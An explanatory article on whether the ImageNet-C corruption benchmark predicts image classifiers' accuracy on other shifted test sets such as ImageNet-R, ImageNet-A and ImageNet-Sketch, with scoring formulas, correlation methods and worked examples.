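# Choosing a robustness benchmark on a limited budget: how well ImageNet-C predicts performance on other shifted test sets

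## What are ImageNet-C and the other shifted test sets?

ImageNet-C is a set of artificially corrupted photographs that researchers use to measure how accurately image classifiers label pictures affected by noise, blur, bad weather and other damage. An image classifier is a program that chooses a label for a photograph from a fixed list. Most research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. A model's clean accuracy is the share of validation images for which its first guess is right, and its clean error is the remaining share.

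Clean accuracy measures how well a model classifies images much like those it was trained on. Images taken in fog or through a dirty phone lens differ from those, and this difference between training data and test data is called a distribution shift. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) write it as a change from a training distribution P_train(X, Y) to a test distribution P_test(X, Y), where X is the image and Y its label. Most of the test sets below aim at the special case of covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between image and label does not. For example, a bus in a snowstorm should still be labeled a bus. There are now so many shifted test sets that running all of them is a burden, so researchers are interested in using one, usually ImageNet-C, to represent the rest.

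Robustness to such shifts has an adversarial and a non-adversarial form. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, put the difference in two formulas:

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

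Here f is the classifier, D is the distribution of labelled images, and C is a list of corruptions that is the same for every model. The first quantity is an average over C, while the second is a worst case over small pixel changes δ, of size at most b, that an attacker chooses for this particular classifier. We consider only the first from here on.

### Building ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by running ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through 15 image-processing functions, each at five strengths or "severities". This produced 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The functions imitate ordinary causes of bad pictures. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, motion blur comes from a moving camera, and frost comes from ice crystals on a lens. The effects range from hardly visible at the lowest severity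 to nearly unrecognisable images at the highest. Where the effect allows it, the function adds random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

| Group | Scored corruptions, with AlexNet's mean error over the five severities | Held-out corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% | Speckle noise 84.5% |
| Blur | Defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% | Gaussian blur 78.7% |
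| Weather | Snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% | Spatter 71.8% |
| Digital | Contrast 85.3%, elastic distortion 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG compression 60.7% | Saturation 65.8% |

The held-out corruptions, one per group, are for checking a new training method while tuning it. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not want people fitting their models to the 15 corruptions used for scoring. However, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports an average over all 19.

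The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. Because compression alone can shift a model's accuracy noticeably, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested most corruptions twice, once from the published files and once computed in memory. Scores on newly generated corruptions are therefore not interchangeable with scores on the published files.

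Other groups have since built more corruption suites. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes three: ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), with ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C; ImageNet-3DCC, whose fog and blur depend on scene depth; and CCC, which applies corruptions in pairs and gradually changes their strength.

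### Scoring

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error of model f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) divides the model's total over the five severities by that of AlexNet, an early and by now weak convolutional network:

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. A second measure asks how far a model falls from its own clean error:

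$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

and relative mCE is again the average over the 15.

Take ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that serves as the reference model in much of this literature. Its clean error is 23.9%, AlexNet's 43.5%. From the published scores one can work back to ResNet-50's mean error under Gaussian noise, about 70.9%, and under JPEG compression, about 46.7%. Then:

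- Gaussian noise: CE = 70.9 / 88.6 = 0.80, and relative CE = (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 1.04.
- JPEG compression: CE = 46.7 / 60.7 = 0.77, and relative CE = (46.7 − 23.9) / (60.7 − 43.5) = 1.33.

If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be 78.5. Over all 15, it is 76.7, and the relative mCE is 105.0. ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rises slightly more from clean to corrupted images because its clean error is lower. Later work mostly accounts for differences in clean accuracy by measuring effective robustness, the accuracy a model has under shift beyond what its clean accuracy predicts.

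Errors are divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted errors on fog and errors on brightness to be comparable before averaging them. In the example, raw errors of 71% and 47% become the nearly equal scores 0.80 and 0.77. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would leave a plain average of errors. But the baseline affects how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise, so a one-point improvement on brightness changes the mCE about 1.6 times as much as a one-point improvement on impulse noise. Relative CE is even more sensitive to the baseline, since JPEG compression adds only 17 points to AlexNet's error and dividing by such a small number inflates the score. SqueezeNet, a compact network with nearly the same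 clean error as AlexNet, has a relative CE of 229 on JPEG compression.

Some papers report mCE as their ImageNet-C result and others report accuracy, so readers comparing papers should check which one is given. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 corresponds to an unweighted mean error of roughly 61%, or an accuracy of 39%.

### The other test sets

Taori and colleagues divide shifts into synthetic ones, which come from modifying existing images to test robustness, and natural ones, which rely on unmodified images. ImageNet-C is synthetic. Every corrupted picture has an undamaged original with the same label, so the whole drop in accuracy is due to the corruption. The cause of a drop is less certain with newly collected photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the validation set from scratch and saw accuracy fall by 11 to 14 points,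 but they could not say which properties of the new images were responsible.

| Test set | What changes | Source of the images | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | As little as possible | New Flickr photographs; paid online workers confirmed the labels | 10,000 in each of three versions | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | Difficulty: unaltered photographs that models get wrong | iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, filtered with ResNet-50 and then by hand | 7,500 | 200 |
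| ImageNet-R | Style and texture: paintings, toys, embroidery, graffiti | Mainly Flickr searches; online workers and then graduate students checked them | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Colour and texture: black-and-white, sketch-like images | A collection by Wang, Ge, Xing and Lipton (2019) | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | Photographs from crowd workers, with controls on all three | 50,000 | 113 shared with ImageNet |
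| Stylized ImageNet | Texture: a style-transfer program repaints the photograph | Existing ImageNet photographs | One per photograph, so 50,000 for the validation set | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames in place of still photographs | An existing video dataset, ImageNet-Vid | 1,109 main frames | 30 broad classes |
| YTBB-Robust | Video frames in place of still photographs | An existing video dataset, YouTube-BB | 2,530 main frames | 24 broad classes |

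Researchers do not always agree on which test sets are natural and which are synthetic. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) group ImageNet-Sketch with the synthesized sets, whereas Taori and colleagues discuss it alongside ImageNet-R as another natural shift. Taori and colleagues' classification fits the definition better, since a drawing is not a modified validation photograph. Liu and colleagues also count ImageNet-V2 as unshifted data, like the validation set.

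Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 depends on which of its three versions is used. Recht and colleagues showed candidate photographs to online workers, recorded what fraction accepted each one as an example of its class, and used these acceptance rates to draw three test sets. The "matched frequency" version imitates the acceptance rates of the original validation images, and average accuracy on it is 11.8 points lower than on the original. Accuracy is 3.2 points lower on the version that takes images with acceptance rates above 70%, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most accepted images. All three contain correctly labelled pictures from the same pool, so the 14-point spread comes entirely from how the pictures were selected. Robustness studies mostly use the matched frequency version.

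Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They deliberately collected images that ImageNet's annotators had been told to exclude, and added line drawings from an earlier collection. The same paper includes Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 naturally blurred Flickr photographs from 100 classes, which they gathered to check whether ImageNet-C's artificial blur behaves like natural blur.

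When a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, its error should be compared with clean error on those same classes. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R is 63.9%, which is 56 points above its clean error of 7.9% on the 200 relevant classes. Comparing it with the ordinary clean error of 23.9% would understate the loss as 40 points. The same applies to ObjectNet and the video sets. Djolonga and colleagues point out that ObjectNet's scenes are so cluttered that the right label can be hard to define, so the set involves more than a pure covariate shift.

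One can score a model on the video sets in two ways. The first uses only the main or "anchor" frames, as with any collection of photographs. The second, the pm-k score, counts an answer as correct only if the model is right on the anchor and on every similar-looking frame up to k steps before and after it, which means up to 21 frames when k = 10. The pm-k score therefore depends on each model's worst frame around each anchor, which makes it more like an adversarial test, although the pixels are unaltered. The sets are also small. Recht and colleagues put the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images at no more than one percentage point, and by the same reasoning the margin for 1,109 frames is about three points.

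ImageNet-A is the one test set on this list whose inclusion is disputed. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs for 200 classes and discarded any that either of two ResNet-50 models classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either model gave the true class more than 15% confidence. They then removed some of the images with the most common misclassifications and picked clear images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, had 8,925 left after the filter, shortlisted 1,452 and kept 80.

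ImageNet-A consists of unaltered images that ResNet-50 misclassified, though humans still get about 90% of them right. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this selection by showing that the failures carry over to models that played no part in it. DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, reaches only about 2% accuracy. Djolonga and colleagues argue, in effect, that the set is still not neutral between models and has a strong selection bias. Taori and colleagues classify it separately, as "adversarially filtered". In their measurements, models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point of clean accuracy brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Because the bend falls at ResNet-50's own accuracy, it looks like an artefact of the filter. The failures do transfer, but ImageNet-A measures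 them on a badly distorted scale, so correlations that include it need separate treatment.

### The claims of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich offered ImageNet-C primarily as a standard test of corruption robustness, so that researchers could not choose the distortions that favored their own methods. They also wrote that progress on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains" because its corruptions are numerous and diverse. They suggested that corruption robustness might be a better measure of progress in learned representations than clean error. Their example was DenseNet-121, which has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7).

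Some evidence supported testing several kinds of corruption. Running a denoising program on images before classification helped ResNet-50 on noisy images, which is all a noise-only test would have measured. But the program also slightly blurred the other images, and the model's mean corruption error (mCE, where higher is worse) rose from 76.7 to 82.1.

The paper offers less support for the wider claim, and one of its results is evidence against it. ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark to ImageNet-C, applies small, gradual changes to an image and measures whether the model's predictions stay stable. Adding batch normalisation, a standard training aid, to the network VGG-19 improved its mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 but slightly worsened one of its two stability scores, from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the two benchmarks measure distinct concepts. An appendix tests whether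 models recognise unfamiliar subtypes of a familiar category, such as a new species of bird, in unaltered photographs. But it presents this as a separate type of robustness and plots the results against clean accuracy, not mCE.

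## How can one tell whether one benchmark tracks the others?

A proxy is a test whose score predicts the scores on tests that nobody has run. To find out whether ImageNet-C can serve as a proxy for other test sets, researchers run a collection of models, the model pool, on all of them and correlate the scores. The correlation depends on the two test sets being compared, the choice of coefficient, what the proxy has to predict, whether researchers adjust the scores for clean accuracy, and which models are in the pool.

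### Correlation coefficients

Suppose n models have scores x₁, …, xₙ on the proxy and y₁, …, yₙ on the target, with means x̄ and ȳ. Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only if the models' scores on the two benchmarks lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in scores on one benchmark that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. Because the coefficient uses the sizes of the differences between scores, one model much weaker than the rest can raise it considerably.

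Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. If no two models tie and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, it simplifies to

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's coefficient compares the models two at a time. If both tests prefer the same model, the pair is concordant, and otherwise it is discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

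Without ties, the proxy orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of models correctly, so a Kendall's τ of 0.6 means it orders 80% of them correctly. This makes τ the easiest coefficient to interpret for someone choosing between two models. But it counts every pair equally, whether the two models differ by a tenth of a point or by forty points.

Both rank coefficients stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the models, whereas Pearson's changes if the rescaling is nonlinear. Because mCE falls as models improve, it should have a strongly negative Pearson correlation with accuracy on other test sets if ImageNet-C is a good proxy for them. For the rank coefficients, one normally ranks the model with the lowest error first, so agreement gives a positive value.

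### Leaving the proxy out of the average

Someone who wants a general idea of robustness will usually want the proxy to predict an average over many test sets. If there are K of them, and s_ij is model i's score on test set j, the leave-one-out average for judging test set k is

$$A_i^{(-k)} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} s_{ij}$$

The proxy has to stay out because it would otherwise help to predict itself. To see how much this matters, give all K test sets the same spread and let every two of them correlate at c. The proxy's correlation with the full average, and with the leave-one-out average, is then

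$$r_{\text{full}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}, \qquad r_{\text{left out}} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{1+(K-2)c}}$$

If four test sets are unrelated, so that their pairwise correlation c is 0, the proxy still correlates at 0.50 with an average that includes it, even though its correlation with the average of the other three is zero. At c = 0.3, the two correlations are 0.69 and 0.41. Including the proxy inflates the correlation less as the number of test sets, K, grows, but most robustness papers use only a handful. The inflation is worse if scores on the proxy vary more across models than scores on the other test sets, because a plain average of percentages gives the most influence to the test set with the widest spread.

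Even with the proxy left out of the average, much of the inflation in the correlation remains if the other sets include a near copy of the proxy, such as a second corruption suite built from similar distortions. Each candidate proxy is also compared with a slightly different average, since the average used to judge ImageNet-C includes ImageNet-R and vice versa. A small difference between two candidates' correlations may come from that alone.

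### Accuracy, accuracy drop and effective robustness

One can correlate models' raw accuracies on two benchmarks. For many purposes this is the right choice, since users care how often a model will be right. But better models tend to be better on everything, and a high correlation may only reflect that.

Taori and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on shifted images and accuracy drop rank two models differently. Model a has 80% accuracy on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, while model b has 90% and 76%. Model b is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for model a, and they would call model a more robust.

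The accuracy drop, acc₁ − acc₂, where acc₁ is clean accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under shift, has two weaknesses as a correction for clean accuracy. Drops on two test sets both contain acc₁, so they can correlate even if the shifted accuracies are unrelated. The drop expected from an ordinary model also varies with clean accuracy.

Effective robustness deals with the second weakness by comparing each model with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy:

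$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect of a model with clean accuracy x. Taori and colleagues estimate it from "standard" models only, meaning models that had just the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set and no special robustness training. They first transform both accuracies with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fit a straight line:

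$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = k + m\cdot\text{logit}(x)$$

Suppose, to make up a simple case, that the fit gives m = 1 and k = −0.5. Then:

- At 80% clean accuracy, logit(0.8) = 1.386, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.886. Converting back gives β = 70.8%. Model a's effective robustness is 75 − 70.8 = +4.2 points.
- At 90% clean accuracy the same steps give β = 84.5%. Model b's effective robustness is 76 − 84.5 = −8.5 points.

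An ordinary model on this line with 80% clean accuracy would drop 9.2 points, while one with 90% would drop only 5.5. Judged by accuracy drop, the second model would look more robust, but both have zero effective robustness.

High effective robustness does not make a model useful. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that mixing a good model with random guessing can put it above the line. On the made-up line above, an ordinary model has 90% clean and 84.5% shifted accuracy. If it guesses at random on half of all images, with 1,000 classes, its accuracies fall to about 45% and 42%. But β(45%) is only about 33%, so this worse model has an effective robustness of +9 points. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a robustness technique changes a model's shifted accuracy, and look for techniques that improve both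 measures.

The answer can change completely depending on which quantity is compared. Taori and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of only about 0.25 between effective robustness on corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. They excluded the standard models, which define the line from which effective robustness is measured and mostly sit close to it. The coefficient therefore describes how well results on the two test sets agree for unusual models.

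### Accuracy on the line, and off it

Effective robustness only makes sense if clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well for ordinary models. Miller and colleagues tested this by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. They evaluated the models and their training checkpoints about 100,000 times. For each pair of clean and shifted test sets, they plotted one accuracy against the other using the probit transform, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function Φ, which behaves much like the logit.

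The points often fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 with an R² of 0.996. Most of the other experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, where R² was 0.990 under fog and 0.940 under brightness changes. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but rarely off it.

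They offer a simple model of why this might happen. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an image is a point in d dimensions with mean yμ and noise of size σ in every direction. The shift moves the mean to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and changes the noise to gσ. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary whose direction is θ,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) + \frac{b}{g\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

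The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how closely θ aligns with Δ. When the dimension d is large, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term is roughly 1/√d in size and the classifiers stay near the line.

The same equation suggests that the linear relationship should fail when θ and Δ are related, as they are if a model has seen extra training data resembling the shifted images or if an attacker chooses Δ after looking at the models. It may also fail if the shift changes the shape of the noise as well as its size, which the equation does not allow for. Miller and colleagues tested this last case on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 when they added Gaussian noise that was equally strong in all directions, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images.

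This matters for ImageNet-C because three of its 15 corruptions are noise. However, Miller and colleagues found that many corruptions follow a straighter line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, though they had no explanation for the difference.

Their clearest exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose shifted test data come from a different hospital. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. R² was 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs left it at 0.39, so randomness in training does not explain the spread. Training with colour changes that imitate the differences between hospitals raised R² to 0.77.

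Another exception came from a poor choice of clean test set. In an early version of iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the training and clean test sets contained pictures from the same bursts. Fine-tuned models did well on the clean test set, probably because some of its pictures were nearly identical to training pictures, but their accuracies at new camera locations varied widely. In a later version, which splits the images by date, the relation between clean accuracy and accuracy at new locations was much clearer, although models pretrained on ImageNet still followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

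Later work found cases where the relation reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show on several datasets that higher accuracy under shift sometimes comes with lower clean accuracy ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution). In those cases, researchers who pick models by clean accuracy will miss the models that do best under shift, and may never notice the trade-off. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features (parts of the input that do not help with the task) can be enough to make the correlation negative. They also prove conditions under which a linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data.

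*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often two models give the same answer, which doesn't require labels for the shifted images. Where clean and shifted accuracy were strongly related, with an R² of at least 0.95, agreement on clean images predicted agreement on shifted images along the same line. Where the accuracies were only weakly related, as on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, clean and shifted agreement were also weakly related. A scattered plot of clean against shifted agreement is therefore a warning against relying on clean accuracy.

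Straight lines also make it hard to interpret a correlation between two shifted test sets. If clean accuracy correlates at r₁ with one and r₂ with the other, the correlation between the two cannot be lower than

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If clean accuracy predicts scores on both ImageNet-C and another test set with an R² of 0.95, the two sets' scores will correlate at 0.90 or higher, even if everything ImageNet-C measures beyond clean accuracy is misleading about the other set.

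### A worked example with six models

*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares few enough models to work through by hand. They are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and come from two families. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images. Proteus learned to reproduce the internal features of larger DINOv2 models, using only the 1.2 million ImageNet training images. The paper compares the two families at three sizes, with a linear classifier on top of each model.

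| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Mean of Sketch, A and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small | 81.2 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 34.1 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| Proteus small | 81.8 | 50.5 | 39.8 | 31.1 | 51.0 | 40.6 |
| DINOv2 base | 83.4 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 56.6 |
| Proteus base | 84.9 | 38.6 | 51.0 | 52.4 | 63.4 | 55.6 |
| DINOv2 large | 86.3 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 71.4 | 74.6 | 68.5 |
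| Proteus large | 86.2 | 29.9 | 59.8 | 68.7 | 73.9 | 67.5 |

The ImageNet-C column is marked only as "lower is better", so it could be mCE or a plain average error. The column uses the same measure for all six models, so they can be compared either way. The last column is the leave-one-out average used to judge ImageNet-C.

Pearson's coefficient between the ImageNet-C error and the last column is −0.97, which looks excellent. The rank coefficients are calculated with the models ordered from best to worst, by lowest error or highest accuracy. The order on ImageNet-C is Proteus large, DINOv2 large, Proteus base, DINOv2 base, Proteus small, DINOv2 small. On the other test sets, the two models within each size are swapped. Every model is therefore off by one rank, the squared differences add up to 6, and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 are in the same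 order in both rankings and 3 are reversed, so Kendall's coefficient is 9/15 = 0.60.

The three discordant pairs are the three pairs of equal size. At every size, Proteus does better on ImageNet-C, by 1.5 to 4.2 points, while DINOv2 does better on the other test sets, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. Subtracting each size's average from both columns flips the Pearson correlation from −0.97 to +0.93. ImageNet-C is therefore a good guide for choosing among sizes, but someone who had already settled on a size, perhaps because of the hardware, would pick the wrong family by following it.

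Despite the high correlation across all models, ImageNet-C can misrank models of the same size. In a straight-line fit, each point of reduction in ImageNet-C error goes with a gain of about 1.16 points in accuracy on the other sets. Proteus small has an error 3.8 points lower than DINOv2 small's, so the fit predicts that it will be 4.4 points more accurate on those sets, but it is 1.9 points less accurate. The fit's typical error is about 3.3 points, which is small compared with the 28 points between the best and worst models but larger than any gap between models of the same size. Across all the models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on the other sets about as well as ImageNet-C does, with a correlation of 0.96, and it costs far less to measure.

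In this example, including the proxy in the average makes it look like a better predictor than it is. If one subtracts the ImageNet-C error from 100 to get an accuracy and averages it with the results on the other three test sets, Proteus base moves ahead of DINOv2 base, 57.1 to 56.8, which matches their order on ImageNet-C. Kendall's coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.73, although the models' results on the other test sets haven't changed.

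How serious the three wrong choices are depends on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. DINOv2 leads on it by about three points at every size, more than sampling error on 7,500 images would explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Proteus may have had too little training data. Without ImageNet-A, DINOv2 small still leads Proteus small by 1.4 points, but the base models tie and the large ones differ by less than 0.2. ImageNet-C would then be clearly wrong about the small pair, and for the other two pairs it would show a difference that hardly exists on Sketch and ImageNet-R. A proxy can therefore rank a wide range of models almost correctly and still be unhelpful or misleading when two models are close.

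### How the model pool affects the correlation

Much of the −0.97 comes from the range of the pool. Suppose the target equals the proxy plus some random scatter with a standard deviation of s points, and the models' proxy scores have a standard deviation of w points. Then

$$r = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}$$

With a scatter of 2 points, the correlation is 0.98 for a pool of models with a spread of 10 points, 0.71 for a spread of 2 points, and 0.45 for a spread of 1 point. The proxy is equally accurate in all three cases. A study that includes AlexNet and other early networks will therefore report higher correlations than one restricted to recent models, though both figures are correct.

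Zhang and colleagues' other results show this on real models. They also tested a very small Proteus and three sizes of DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet with labels and a conventional teacher network. Over all ten models, the correlation between ImageNet-C error and the mean of the other three sets is −0.96. Without the two smallest and two largest models, it weakens to −0.83. The typical prediction error is 4.7 points in the full pool and 6.0 in the reduced one, so the proxy is not especially precise in either pool. The very small and very large models widen the range of scores, which makes the errors look small by comparison. Reporting the prediction error in points next to any correlation helps because readers can compare it directly with the gap between two candidate models.

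A correlation is also weaker evidence when the models are related. The six models here are three sizes of two families, and one family learned from the other, so they are not six independent observations. Averaging the two families at each size gives three points that lie almost perfectly on a line. Most of the evidence for the correlation is therefore that bigger models do better on everything. Even for six unrelated models, a Pearson coefficient of −0.97 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.74 to almost −1, and the uncertainty is greater for related models.

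Adding more models from the same families can make a proxy look better without improving it. If the example had k sizes of the same two families, and ImageNet-C always ranked the sizes correctly and the families incorrectly, Kendall's coefficient would be 1 − 2/(2k − 1), which is 0.60 for three sizes and 0.89 for ten. ImageNet-C would still pick the wrong family at every size. Training checkpoints have a similar effect, since a single network passes through a wide range of accuracies as it trains, and its checkpoints alone can form a whole line of points.

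Including models from less closely related families can reveal errors in predicting one benchmark from another that a pool of close relatives would hide. DeiT small and DINOv2 small have the same clean accuracy, 81.2%, and almost the same ImageNet-C error, 54.6 and 54.3. But DeiT small averages 9.5 points lower on Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Neither clean accuracy nor ImageNet-C predicts this gap, which is five times as large as the biggest difference between DINOv2 and Proteus at the same size. A correlation study is most informative when its models resemble the ones the reader is choosing between. For someone comparing training methods, that means models of similar size and accuracy, and for someone who may switch methods, it means a pool that includes several of them.

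## Which corruption suite best predicts the average of the other test sets?

A suite that draws evenly on different kinds of image damage seems to predict the other test sets slightly better than ImageNet-C does, but the evidence is too thin to be sure, and most of it comes from one comparison. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) compared ImageNet-C with ImageNet-P, its companion benchmark of small, gradual changes, and with thousands of suites generated from 40 corruptions. For each suite, the paper measured how well models' accuracy drops on that suite correlated with their drops on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. None of these five is a corruption suite, so no correlation is inflated by comparing a suite with itself or a near copy.

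### When two corruptions measure the same thing

A benchmark with many corruptions may still test few distinct kinds of robustness. If every network that is robust to Gaussian noise is also robust to shot noise, testing both mostly measures the same ability twice. The same three researchers had proposed a way to detect this earlier that year, in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021). They count two corruptions as overlapping if training a network on one makes it more robust to the other.

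To measure the overlap of corruptions c₁ and c₂, one trains three copies of the same network. The standard copy sees only clean images. Copy m₁ sees clean images mixed half and half with images damaged by c₁, and copy m₂ does the same with c₂. For each copy m and corruption c, let $R_c^m$ be its accuracy on images damaged by c divided by its accuracy on clean images. The overlapping score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

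The first fraction compares the gain in robustness to c₂ from training on c₁ with the gain from training on c₂ itself. The second fraction does the same with c₁ and c₂ swapped. Identical corruptions score 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one doesn't improve robustness to the other.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the standard copy keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under c₁ and 50% under c₂. Training on c₁ raises these to 80% and 60%, and training on c₂ raises them to 60% and 90%. On c₂, training on c₁ gains 10 points, a quarter of the 40 gained by training on c₂ itself. On c₁, training on c₂ gains 20 points, half of the 40 gained by training on c₁ itself. The overlapping score is the average of these two fractions, 0.375.

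Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C's corruptions, using two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. This took thirty training runs and two weeks on one GPU. The pattern was much the same for both networks. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression all damage fine texture, and they overlap substantially. An average over ImageNet-C therefore gives more weight to robustness to damaged texture than to, say, changes in brightness.

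The check used five versions of ResNet-50, one standard and four trained for robustness. SIN+IN adds stylized images to the training set, AugMix blends several distorted copies of each picture, ANT adds noise chosen to be hard for the network, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through other neural networks. The table gives mean corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better. The column for all 15 corruptions is a weighted average of the two before it.

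| ResNet-50 version | Noises, blurs and pixelation (8) | Other ImageNet-C corruptions (7) | All 15 | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 77 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 70 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 66 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 64 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 72 |

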